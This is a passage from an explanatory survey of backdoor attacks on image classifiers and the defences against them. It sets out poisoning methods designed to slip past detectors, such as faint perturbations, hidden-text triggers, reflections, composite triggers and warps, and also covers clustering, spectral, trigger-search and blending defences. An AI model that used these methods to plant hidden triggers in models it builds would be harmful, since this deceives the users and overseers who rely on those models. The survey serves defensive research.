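The second proposal of 2018 was *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the overlay attack. Their method divides each class into two groups instead of scoring images along one direction. It takes the outputs, or activations, of the network's last hidden layer, compresses each image's vector to ten numbers, and uses the k-means algorithm to group the vectors around two centres.

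Because k-means splits even a clean class in two, the defender still has to decide whether one of the clusters is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose three checks:

- **Size.** In most of their experiments, a poisoned class split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one, while clean classes split more evenly. But one clean class split 70 to 30, and a class with 30 per cent poison split 71 to 29, so size alone could not tell them apart.
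- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so the two ranges overlap slightly.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and asks it to label the removed images. If they are clean, most should get their given label back. If they are poisoned, most should get the label of the class they came from. The score is the number that keep their label divided by the number that go to the most common other class. It was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

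Reclassification was the most reliable check, but it requires another round of training. It also reveals which class the poisoned images came from, so the defender can correct their labels instead of discarding the images. On handwritten digits, continuing to train the model on the relabeled images took 14 passes through them, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data.

With 10 per cent of each digit class poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97 per cent of images correctly. The same procedure on raw pixels sorted 58.6 per cent correctly, which is direct evidence that training exposes the poison. But with 33 per cent poisoned, raw pixels reached 90.8 per cent, so using the trained model's features gave a much smaller advantage. The method also sorted every example correctly in tests on road signs with sticky notes and film reviews with an added signature.

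These were easy cases, with conspicuous triggers and at least a tenth of the target class poisoned. Guo and colleagues note that clean and poisoned features separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10.

### SCAn: one group or two?

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Demon in the Variant* that the early defences all relied on the trigger largely determining an image's feature vector, whatever else the picture shows, as it does in ordinary backdoors. They found that a network trained on triggered images from only one class of road sign gave the target label to more than half of all triggered images, including those from other classes.

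To break this pattern, Tang and colleagues added cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network must then learn a narrower rule, such as "a stop sign with the trigger is a speed limit sign". With attack images making up 2 per cent of the training data and cover images 0.1 per cent, the attack succeeded on 97.0 per cent of triggered images from the chosen class and 12.1 per cent of those from other classes. The poisoned features depended on the picture as well as the trigger, and they overlapped with the clean ones in a two-dimensional plot.

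Their defence, SCAn, compares each class with the rest of the data. It treats a feature vector as a sum of two parts:

r = μ + e

Here μ is the identity of the class (whose face it is, for instance) and e is the variation within it, such as pose or lighting. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates it from a small set of trusted images, then fits each class in two ways, as one group around a single average and as two groups around separate averages. The test statistic is

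J = Σ [d²(r, μ) − d²(r, μⱼ)]

where μ is the average for the whole class, μⱼ is the average of the group containing r, and d² is squared distance measured in units of the natural variation. A gap of two units therefore counts for more in a direction where clean images hardly vary.

Splitting any class in two improves the fit, so SCAn looks for classes where it improves unusually much. It divides the difference between each class's J and the median J by the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. After a standard rescaling, SCAn treats any class that scores above 7.39 as poisoned.

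Tang and colleagues tested the defences on many models with the narrower backdoor, setting each defence to catch 95 per cent of the poisoned classes. On road signs, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5 per cent of clean classes, while SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15 per cent. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering wrongly flagged 21.1 per cent and SCAn 0 per cent. SCAn also detected the class targeted by a Hello Kitty overlay at an opacity of 0.2.

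A drawback of SCAn is that it needs images the defender can trust. The comparison used 1,000, though in another test 0.3 per cent of the dataset was enough. With 1 per cent of the dataset as trusted images, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker planted eight or more triggers for different classes. SCAn also assumes that images vary in the same way within every class. This is more plausible for faces or road signs than for a mixture of ships and frogs, although SCAn did well on CIFAR-10.

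### SPECTRE: shrinking the natural variation

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the spectral signatures method often missed poisoned images because it used only the direction of greatest variance. That direction may reflect a large natural difference among clean images, while the poison lies along a direction in which clean images vary little.

Suppose that clean features have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and that 2.5 per cent of the class is poisoned and shifted by 5 along the second. The poison raises the second variance only to about 1.6. The first direction still has the greatest variance, so spectral signatures use that direction and miss the poison. If the defender whitens the features, rescaling them so that clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction, the second direction has the greatest variance.

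The defender does not know which images are clean, however, and the poison distorts any ordinary estimate of the variances. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics, methods designed to give good estimates even when some of the data are corrupt. It works on one class at a time:

1. Project the features onto a smaller number of main directions, k.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples robustly. (The covariance records the variance in every direction.)
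3. Whiten all the features with these estimates.
4. Score the examples, remove the highest scores and retrain.

The first step is necessary because the theory behind the robust estimate requires a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of features, but the network had 4,096 features and each CIFAR-10 class had only 5,000 images. No fixed k worked for every attack. With k at 20, the filter found none of the poison in its worst case. Hayase and colleagues instead try many values and keep the one that gives the highest average outlier score. This method found at least 87 per cent of the poison in every attack they used to compare choices of k.

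SPECTRE also compromises between two ways of scoring images. Distance along the leading direction works when the poison lies mostly in that direction, and total distance from the centre works when it is spread over several. In a single-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the leading direction left 118 of them in the data, while scoring by total distance left 3. In a weaker three-pixel attack, the two scores left 5 and 22 respectively. SPECTRE's score, which gives more weight to directions with more variance left after whitening, left none in the single-pixel attack and 5 in the three-pixel attack.

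These are the attack success rates, in per cent, after Hayase and colleagues applied each filter and retrained the model. The wave is a global trigger because it adds a regular pattern of stripes to the whole image.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |
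| Wave | 500 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 0.4 |
| Wave | 125 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 88.9 | 0.0 |

With 125 poisoned images carrying a single-pixel trigger, spectral signatures made the attack stronger, because the filter removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones, which then made up a larger share of the class. Against the wave trigger, the filter had no effect even with 500 poisoned images, although the same number of single-pixel images were easy to find. Training alone had evidently not made the wave the largest source of variation in the features. The poison was still detectable there, since SPECTRE removed 493 of the 500 images.

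Hayase and colleagues found 124 of the 125 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger when they whitened the features with a robust covariance estimate, but only 51 with an ordinary one. SPECTRE also found all 125 poisoned images in a clean-label attack that marked the corners of slightly distorted images, while spectral signatures found 1 and clustering found 17.

Unlike SCAn, SPECTRE needs no trusted images, but the defender must still estimate how much of the data is poisoned. It also assumes that clean features roughly follow a bell curve in the directions it keeps.

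### A 2025 reassessment on computer code

Some failures of spectral signatures may come from poor settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested the filter on models trained on computer code, where the trigger might be a line that never runs or a changed variable name. They varied the number of directions used for scoring, the model that supplied the features and the share of examples removed. The usual settings were not the best in two-thirds of the attack scenarios. In one scenario, with 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29 per cent of the time with better ones.

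No single combination was best throughout, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure attack success to choose between them. Researchers usually measure recall instead, the share of poisoned examples that the filter removes, but Le and colleagues found that it correlated only weakly with attack success after retraining. Tran and colleagues' experiments give one reason. The 57 poisoned images left after filtering were too few to preserve that backdoor, but the same number might have been enough for a more easily learned trigger. Le and colleagues propose another proxy that tracks attack success more closely. Their results show that settings matter, but because they concern code, they do not show which settings suit images.

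### Neural Cleanse: searching a model for its trigger

All these filters need the training data. A customer who receives only a finished model has to examine the model itself. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to do this, a form of trigger inversion. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign other images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the patch is probably exploiting a backdoor.

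The search uses the patch formula for T(x) given earlier, but lets the mask m take any value between 0 and 1, so that the patch can be partly transparent. It minimises

L(f(T(x)), t) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the model gives the label t, and |m| is the sum of all the mask's values. The weight λ controls how strongly the search favours small masks, and the method adjusts it so that the patch works on more than 99 per cent of the images. The defender compares the mask sizes using the median absolute deviation, as in SCAn, and treats a class as suspect if its mask is small enough to score above 2.

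Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this method on six backdoored models, four with a white square covering about 1 per cent of the image and two with marks covering 7 per cent. All six scored above 3, while the matching clean models scored below 2. The method was less precise at identifying the target class. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, it flagged the target class and 23 others. Searching every class of that model took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut.

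The method depends on the trigger being small, as measured by the sum of the mask's values across the image. A solid 4 × 4 square has a mask size of 16. An overlay at an opacity of 0.2 fits the same formula with a mask of 0.2 everywhere, which adds up to about 205 on a 32 × 32 image. The overlay may be much harder to see, but its mask is nearly thirteen times as large. A warp does not fit the formula, because no fixed mask and pattern can move the pixels of every image. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such methods assume a static pattern in the image and miss triggers such as a change of style.

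A large trigger does not always escape detection. In one of the models with a 7 per cent mark, the original mask had a size of 3,481, but the search found one of size 311, in a different part of the image, that also worked. The network had learned a broader rule than the attacker's exact trigger, so a small pattern could activate the backdoor. The same could happen with a global trigger.

### STRIP: does the answer survive a second picture?

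*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each incoming image while the model is in use. The defender blends the image with many clean ones, one at a time, and looks at the model's predictions. A clean image of a cat blended in turn with a ship, a dog and a lorry should produce varied, uncertain predictions. If the image contains a trigger, the model may keep predicting the target label whatever the image is blended with.

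STRIP measures this variety by entropy, averaged over N blended images:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

where pₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives class i for blend n. The entropy is 0 if the model is always certain and 3.32 if it always spreads its probability equally over ten classes. To set a threshold, the defender measures the entropy of clean images and picks a value that would reject, say, 1 per cent of them. Any image below the threshold is suspect. The procedure requires neither the training data nor access to the model's weights.

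With 100 blends per image and 1 per cent of clean images rejected, STRIP detected every triggered image in the main tests on CIFAR-10 and road signs. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, it missed 1.85 per cent of triggered images. STRIP does not rely on the trigger being a small patch, so a trigger that covers the whole image does not in itself defeat it. It also separated clean images from ones with a Hello Kitty overlay at an opacity of 0.3, but by a narrow margin. The lowest entropy for a clean image was 0.0035 and the highest for a triggered one was 0.0024, whereas with a small patch the corresponding figures were 0.029 and less than 0.00000001.

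STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image and still working after that image is blended with another. A faint overlay could stop working after blending, because averaging two images in equal parts halves the overlay's opacity. Lin and colleagues found that a backdoor often fails when the overlay is fainter in use than in training.

The first requirement fails for the narrower backdoors of Tang and colleagues, which need both the trigger and a particular kind of picture. On road signs, STRIP could catch 95 per cent of those triggered images only by rejecting 75.4 per cent of clean ones. Even when the researchers used their knowledge of the attack's class to blend only with images from it, STRIP rejected 54.2 per cent of clean images. Neural Cleanse also relies on a trigger that works on any image, and at the same detection rate it wrongly flagged 95.3 per cent of clean classes.

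## 2018–2020: Hidden patterns, reflections and mixed photographs

In 2017, Chen and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty cartoon into face photographs and labelled them with false names. Anyone who noticed the cartoon would have known that something was wrong, and the false names were a second clue. Over the next three years, attackers made the pattern too faint to see or chose one that could plausibly appear in a photograph. Some also left every label correct.

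### Faint dots and hidden text

Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, divided each image into small squares and brightened the pixel at the same position in each square. In one version, every second pixel in every second row becomes 10 steps brighter. If all three colours change, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 34 dB, the same as for the global trigger in the first section's worked example.

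They computed a second pattern using a substitute network. An algorithm finds the smallest change that would push each image of one class towards the target class, and adds these changes into one shared pattern that alters each pixel value by at most 10 steps. The pattern therefore moves images closer to the target class even before any poisoning. The attacker relabels the altered images as the target class and adds them to the training data. On German road signs, 6,000 such images, or 2.8 per cent of the training set, gave an average success rate above 90 per cent, although the attacker knew neither the victim's network nor its data. The dot pattern reached at most 88.22 per cent.

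Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, hid text in the image file. A computer stores each colour value as eight binary digits, and changing the last digit changes the value by only one, such as from 142 to 143. The researchers wrote the word "Apple" 100 times over these last digits. This took 4,000 binary digits, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the text also took up the second-last digit of 928 of them. No value changed by more than three. The LPIPS distance from the original was 0.00014, compared with 0.0238 for a small visible patch.

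They poisoned about 200 images, 4 per cent of one CIFAR-10 class, and gave them the target label. The trigger then worked on 96.6 per cent of test images from that class. When they relabelled road-sign images without hiding any text in them, the success rate was about 2 per cent or less, so the network had learned to detect the hidden digits.

A program may still easily find a trigger that people cannot see. The text overwrites the last digits, so these digits are the same in every poisoned image, which would practically never happen by chance. *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Sample Specific Triggers* (2021) avoids this regularity by using a neural network to turn the attacker's text into different faint noise for each image. Such fine detail is also fragile. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that ordinary image compression can destroy hidden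 triggers and seriously weaken most existing attacks.

### Why a correct label weakens the trigger

All of these attacks used false labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed that a defender can easily exploit this. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how poorly each label matched its image. The 300 worst matches included about 20 of the poisoned images, some of them plainly mislabelled.

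Correct labels remove that clue, but they also remove most of the training signal that would teach the network the trigger. With the standard loss function, training on an image pushes up the score of its labelled class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that class. If the network gives "bird" a probability of 98 per cent for a triggered bird and 2 per cent for a triggered cat labelled "bird", the push is 0.02 for the bird and 0.98 for the cat, or 49 times as large. When Turner and colleagues put a patch only on correctly labelled images, the attack succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time for only one target class, even with a quarter of the class's images poisoned.

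They made the poisoned images harder to recognise so that the network would have to rely on the trigger. One method adds a small change computed to mislead another network. The other uses an image generator to move the picture slightly towards a different class. In both cases the picture still matches its label to a person, but the attacker must alter it twice, once to obscure the subject and once to add the trigger.

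### Stripes

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, used correct labels without obscuring the subject. They added the same wave to every row of a road-sign image:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m)

Here i is the row, j is the column, m is the number of columns, f is the number of waves across the image and Δ is their height. The value depends only on the column, so the picture gets soft vertical stripes. With 32 columns and six waves, each pair of light and dark stripes is about five pixels wide. Barni and colleagues set Δ to 20 steps in training and judged the stripes almost invisible. But they are not especially faint by the usual measure, the signal-to-noise ratio. Their average squared change is 20²/2 = 200, which gives a ratio of 25.1 dB, about the same as for Tajalli and colleagues' visible patch.

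The attack on handwritten digits used a ramp, v(i, j) = jΔ/m, which gradually brightens the dark background from left to right. The network had trouble detecting the ramp in images of road signs because they have more texture.

The attacker can wait until after training to choose which other classes to attack. These are the success rates on digits, as ranges over four target digits, after training with a ramp of height 30:

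| Share of target class poisoned | Same ramp in use (%) | Ramp twice as strong in use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23–77 | 34–91 |
| 30% | 49–73 | 77–88 |
| 40% | 69–91 | 86–99 |

Road signs were harder to attack. With 20 per cent of the target class poisoned, success rates for four target signs were between 26 and 73 per cent at the lowest strength tested and between 78 and 93 per cent at the highest. These figures overstate the overall success rate, because they average only the seven most easily attacked of the 15 other classes.

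Adding more poison doesn't always help the attacker. Barni and colleagues note that the network should treat the signal as sufficient for the target class but not necessary, or it will stop recognising clean images of that class. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues put a patch on every CIFAR-10 image of the target class. Clean accuracy was 85 per cent, compared with 94 per cent when they patched a tenth of the class. The target class makes up a tenth of the test images, so the nine-point gap suggests that the network could hardly recognise that class without the patch.

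### The price of honest labels

The attacks by Barni and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues used similar amounts of poison, measured as a share of the whole training set. Barni and colleagues estimated that keeping the labels correct takes about ten times as much poison, but they compared their own 20 to 40 per cent of one class with Liao and colleagues' 1 to 4 per cent of the whole set. Twenty per cent of one road-sign class out of 16 is about 1.25 per cent of all the images, and 40 per cent of one digit class is about 4 per cent.

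The drawbacks in this case were a stronger signal and a lower success rate. The stripes were 20 steps high in training, compared with Liao and colleagues' 10-step limit, and often had to be stronger still to trigger the backdoor.

It is fairer to compare attacks that use the same type of trigger. Turner and colleagues' patch mostly failed with a quarter of a class poisoned using correctly labelled images, which is 1,250 images if the class has 5,000. Tajalli and colleagues needed only 150 mislabelled images for a patch that succeeded every time. The networks and patches differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that attacks with correct labels usually need many more poisoned images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the same pattern across later work, with clean-label attacks needing a higher poisoning rate and still succeeding less often.

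### A second photograph, as if seen in glass

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, also kept the labels correct, but replaced the stripes with something that occurs in ordinary photographs. Their attack, Refool, adds a second picture that looks like a reflection in a window:

T(x) = x + x_R ⊗ k

Here x_R is the second photograph, and ⊗ k means that a small filter k dims, blurs or doubles it before it is added to x. A reflection adds its light to the scene behind the glass, so x stays at full strength, unlike in the 2017 overlay.

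Liu and colleagues imitate three optical situations:

- **Both scenes in focus.** The filter only dims the reflection, to between 5 and 40 per cent of its brightness.
- **Reflection out of focus.** The camera focuses on the object behind the glass, so the filter blurs the reflection.
- **Thick glass.** Light bounces off both the front and the back of the pane, so the filter produces two copies of the reflection, slightly apart.

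Some photographs make better triggers than others, so Liu and colleagues tested which worked best as reflections. They started with 5,000 pictures from a public collection and repeatedly trained a network on images poisoned with 200 of them. After each round, they scored every reflection by how many other images it made the network assign to the target class, and used the scores to choose the next 200. They ran this selection only on German road signs, then reused the final set on the other datasets.

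They poisoned 20 per cent of the target class in each dataset and ran the stripes and Turner and colleagues' attack at the same rate. All three attacks in this table kept the labels correct:

| Dataset | Share of all images poisoned (%) | Obscured image with patch: success (%) | Stripes: success (%) | Reflections: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | 3.16 | 78.03 | 73.26 | 91.67 |
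| Belgian road signs | 2.31 | 46.25 | 51.89 | 85.70 |
| Chinese road signs | 0.91 | 63.63 | 57.39 | 91.70 |
| Faces | 0.57 | 78.67 | 69.01 | 81.30 |
| Twelve ImageNet classes | 3.27 | 55.38 | 63.84 | 82.11 |

The Chinese set had 2,028 training images, so about 18 poisoned images were enough for a 91.70 per cent success rate. Clean accuracy fell by about two points at most. Reflections succeeded more often than both rival attacks without needing more poisoned data. The comparison may understate the rivals, though, because BadNets, which succeeds almost every time elsewhere, succeeded only 11 to 43 per cent of the time in these experiments.

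The reflections are not very faint. On German road signs, the poisoned images had an average SSIM of 0.828 against their originals, lower than the 0.978 that Tajalli and colleagues measured for a warp on CIFAR-10. Refool depends on the change looking natural, and it resisted several defences. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the backdoored models on any of the five datasets. When Liu and colleagues retrained the last layer of the road-sign network on clean images, the stripes' success rate fell from 73 to 25 per cent in four passes, while the reflections' rate was still above 60 per cent after 15. Compressing the test images as JPEGs lowered the reflections' success rate only from 91.67 to 90.98 per cent.

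Software for removing reflections cut the attack's success rate from 82.11 to 36.93 per cent on the ImageNet photographs, but only to 85.01 per cent on the German road signs.

### Why a mixed photograph is harder to call an anomaly

A filter that looks for strange images would struggle to detect these reflections, because both layers come from ordinary photographs and have natural edges, textures and lighting. Real collections already contain shop windows, wet roads and the occasional double exposure. Liu and colleagues show three photographs from a public test set that contain reflections, and a classifier had mislabelled all three. A cartoon repeated across a few dozen faces would be much harder to explain as natural. A defender who removed every image with a reflection would lose genuine data and still not know whether anyone had planted any of them.

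Refool also uses many photographs, whereas the 2017 attack used one pattern. This weakens the test described earlier, which looks along a single direction. Each reflection is the average photograph plus its own deviation from that average. If the 200 deviations are unrelated, their average is about 7 per cent (1/√200) as long as a typical deviation. The poisoned images then share little except a dim copy of the average photograph. This copy mostly brightens them slightly, which is hard to detect because ordinary pictures vary greatly in brightness.

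This argument applies to pixels. To give all the poisoned images the same label, the network must find something they share, and that could show up in its features. Liu and colleagues did not test filters that search for groups of images with similar features. They also took the reflections for their attack images from the same selected set as the training reflections, so their results don't show whether the network had learned those particular reflections or reflections in general. If it had learned reflections in general, an ordinary picture taken through a window might set off the backdoor.

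### Two familiar things in one picture

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, built a trigger entirely from things the model was meant to recognise. A face-recognition network might name A and B correctly when each appears alone, but answer C when both are in the picture. Each poisoned example has the form

(mixer(x_A, x_B), C)

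where x_A and x_B are images from the two trigger classes and C is the target label.

The mixer joins parts of two images rather than averaging them. For small CIFAR-10 pictures, it joins half of one to half of the other, and for faces it cuts out one face and pastes it beside the other. The collage has a visible seam and a label that matches neither part, so anyone inspecting the training images would notice it. But Lin, Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model and delivers only the finished version. The attack is concealed when the model is used, because an unedited photograph of the two people can set off the backdoor.

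The seam also affected training. When the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network to label combined aeroplanes and cars as birds, the attack succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time, but mostly because the network had learned to associate a straight line down the middle with birds. ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons to look for hidden triggers, recovered the line. They then added correctly labelled collages of two images from the same class, so that the seam no longer pointed to any one class. The attack's success rate fell to 80.8 per cent, and ABS could no longer distinguish the model from a clean one. The model's accuracy on clean images was 82.4 per cent, against 82.7 for the clean model.

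With faces, the trigger worked 86.3 per cent of the time when only A and B appeared and 81.7 per cent when they appeared beside somebody else. The attacker poisoned only 467 of about 600,000 training images in each pass, but made new collages for every pass, so the network trained on many more in total. The researchers also trained an object detector to report a traffic light whenever a person held an umbrella overhead. For this, the team used natural photographs of people with umbrellas instead of collages, and the backdoor worked on new photographs.

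Neural Cleanse scored the CIFAR-10 model at 1.26 and a clean one at 1.37, both well below its threshold of 2. This is not surprising, since a patch that suggests both an aeroplane and a car has to be fairly large. The scan of the face model had not finished after four days, so there is no result for it.

Lin, Xu and colleagues also looked for traces of the combination by mixing pairs of test images from all classes and counting the model's predictions. Backdoored models classified mixtures containing aeroplanes or cars as birds unusually often. This test identified all six of their backdoored CIFAR-10 models, but it worked poorly when the defender combined the images differently from the attacker. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) introduces a later detector and reports that it also flagged the bird class.

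### Mixup, the same arithmetic with different labels

Many engineers blend photographs for a legitimate reason. Mixup, a standard training method, averages two randomly chosen training images and averages their labels in the same proportions:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The first line is the 2017 overlay formula with a second training image in place of the pattern. *AdaptGuard* (2023) describes the overlay as a mixup-style calculation, but the labels differ. Mixup labels an image that is 80 per cent cat and 20 per cent ship as 80 per cent "cat" and 20 per cent "ship", while an attacker labels it entirely as the target class.

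The resemblance to mixup images does little to hide an attack, because training software usually creates those images as it runs and does not store them in the dataset. A blended photograph in the stored files still needs another explanation, such as a reflection.

Mixup may not work as a defence, even though it blurs every image, including the poisoned ones. When it averages a poisoned image with a clean one in equal parts, it halves both the strength of the trigger and the weight of the target label, so the network can still learn that a stronger trigger calls for more weight on the target class.

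Borgnia and colleagues tested mixup as a defence on CIFAR-10, using small patches on correctly labelled images. Mixup lowered the attack's success rate from 57 to 42 per cent when a tenth of the target class was patched, but the rate stayed at 100 per cent when the whole class was patched. CutMix, which replaces a rectangle of one image with the same area of another, lowered those rates to 23 and 36 per cent. The researchers suggest CutMix works better because it can cut through the patch, while mixup leaves it whole. CutMix would probably do less against a global trigger, since any piece of the image carries part of the trigger.

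In the closest test to an overlay, Liu and colleagues found that training with mixup lowered the success of the reflection attack from 91.67 to 87.08 per cent and raised clean accuracy from 86.30 to 87.79 per cent. They report using the Chinese road signs for this test, but the starting figures match those for the German ones. On this evidence, mixup is worth using for its accuracy but offers little protection against a blended photograph.

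## 2021–2022: Warping, rotating and recolouring the image

Most global triggers before 2021 added something to the picture, such as a cartoon, stripes or a reflection. In 2021 and 2022, several groups built triggers that instead move the existing pixels slightly, rotate or shift the whole picture, or change its colours by a fixed rule.

### A slightly stretched photograph

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, warped each image as if someone had printed it on a rubber sheet and stretched the sheet unevenly. The attacker draws one random warp and applies it to every poisoned image and every attack image:

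1. Lay a coarse grid of points over the image, four by four in the main experiments. Give each point a random horizontal and vertical displacement, scaled so that the average size equals a chosen strength s.
2. Interpolate smoothly between the grid points to get a displacement for every pixel, and trim any that would reach past the edge of the image.
3. Fill each pixel of the new image with the value found at the displaced position in the old one.

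In symbols,

T(x)(p) = x(p + M(p))

where p is a pixel's position and M(p) is its displacement. Nguyen and Tran set s to 0.5, which on their description means that the grid points move by half a pixel on average in each direction. A displaced position usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the nearest ones. If the position lies three-tenths of the way from a pixel of brightness 100 to one of brightness 200, the new value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. This step is known as resampling.

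For small displacements, the change at each pixel is roughly

T(x)(p) − x(p) ≈ M(p) · ∇x(p)

where ∇x(p) is the slope of the brightness at that point. A clear sky therefore stays almost as it was, while the edges of objects change the most. Averaging several hundred warped photographs would not reveal a pattern as it would with an overlay. The same displacement brightens an edge that runs from dark to light and darkens one that runs from light to dark, so the changes largely cancel out.

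Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who fully controls training and delivers a finished model. They poisoned 10 per cent of the images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.15 per cent and the attack succeeded 99.55 per cent of the time. Success rates on handwritten digits, German road signs and faces were between 98.78 and 99.86 per cent. Eight different random warps gave almost the same results on CIFAR-10, so the attack does not depend on choosing a particular warp.

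Weaker warps were harder for the network to learn. When the displacements were very small, it treated the poisoned images much like clean images with wrong labels, and the attack succeeded less often.

The researchers also displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 98 per cent of the clean photographs correctly and gave the target label to 96 per cent of the warped ones, so the trigger can survive being photographed, but the attacker still has to warp the image digitally first.

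### Why the first models failed a trigger search

Training on warped images with false labels produced a working backdoor. But Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch that makes a model assign any image to one class, detected the backdoored models. For the "airplane" class, the search found a large pattern shaped like an aeroplane in a clean CIFAR-10 model, but only a few scattered points in the backdoored one. Nguyen and Tran concluded that the network had learned "pixel-wise artifacts" rather than the warp itself.

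They don't identify these artefacts, but resampling is a likely source. Where the displacement is half a pixel, each new value averages two old ones, which halves the variance of any fine, random grain, while zero displacement leaves the grain unchanged. Every poisoned image has the same displacements, so the slightly blurred and slightly sharper spots are always in the same places. A network could detect these local differences without learning how the image had moved, and a few well-placed dots might then imitate them.

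To remedy this, Nguyen and Tran also trained the network on correctly labelled images distorted by the attacker's warp plus fresh random displacements, a method they call noise mode. These images also show signs of resampling, so those signs no longer predict the target label. The network has to learn the attacker's particular warp to distinguish the poisoned images from these. Lin, Xu and colleagues had used the same idea with their correctly labelled collages.

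The resulting CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.55 per cent of images with the randomly altered warps, close to its accuracy on clean images. Neural Cleanse no longer flagged the models on any of the four datasets. On the digit dataset and CIFAR-10, the backdoored models scored lower than clean models.

STRIP also failed to separate warped from clean images, because blending an image with others disrupts the warp. Removing neurons that were inactive on clean images did not help either, because clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack success rate.

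To test their attack against the spectral signatures defence, Nguyen and Tran scored 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images along the direction in which their features varied most. The scores of the two groups overlapped completely. Nguyen and Tran suggest that their backdoor, unlike ordinary ones, does not depend on a few dominant neurons.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used only one direction. Spectral signatures also missed Hayase and colleagues' wave trigger, but SPECTRE caught it. Nguyen and Tran did not test SPECTRE. Nguyen and Tran's models also benefited from the extra training images, so the result does not show how well a filter would work against an attacker who could only add some warped images to the training data.

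### Forty people and fifty road signs

To test whether people could see the triggers, Nguyen and Tran picked 25 images at random from the German road-sign dataset. For each type of attack, they made an altered version of every image and mixed these with the originals. They taught 40 people how the attacks worked and what to look for, then asked each person which of the 50 images were genuine. This gave 2,000 answers per attack.

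Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, repeated the test with the same set-up and added their own trigger, which reduces the number of colour shades. The figures are percentages of wrong answers:

| Trigger | 2021: altered images missed | 2021: originals called altered | 2022: altered images missed | 2022: originals called altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| Overlay | 1.4 | 10.1 | 2.3 | 7.2 |
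| Stripes | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Reflections | 2.3 | 13.1 | 5.2 | 14.5 |
| Warp | 38.6 | 17.4 | 42.0 | 21.8 |
| Fewer shades | – | – | 50.7 | 48.1 |

The participants missed only 14 of 1,000 overlaid images in the first test, fewer than with any other trigger, including the visible patch. Spreading a trigger across the whole image evidently does not hide it. The result also contradicts Barni and colleagues' description of their stripes as almost invisible, at least for people who know what to look for.

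Nguyen and Tran do not state the overlay's opacity, so the 1.4 per cent figure applies to one overlay of unknown strength. It does not show that people would spot the faintest overlays, such as Chen and colleagues' cartoon at 0.02 opacity.

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) reports a smaller test in which 40 people judged ten altered and ten original images per attack. They missed 2.0 per cent of overlays and 42.3 per cent of warps. *Poison Ink* (2021) also describes patches, overlays, stripes and reflections as easy to tell from clean images.

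Participants often spotted the warp that Nguyen and Tran call imperceptible, and got 72 per cent of all answers right. Nguyen and Tran compare the 38.6 per cent of warped images that people missed with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but this leaves out the originals, most of which people recognised. Participants most often caught warps that left a round sign not quite round or a straight edge slightly curved. Only the reduced colour shades brought people down to the level of guessing, with 49.4 per cent of answers wrong.

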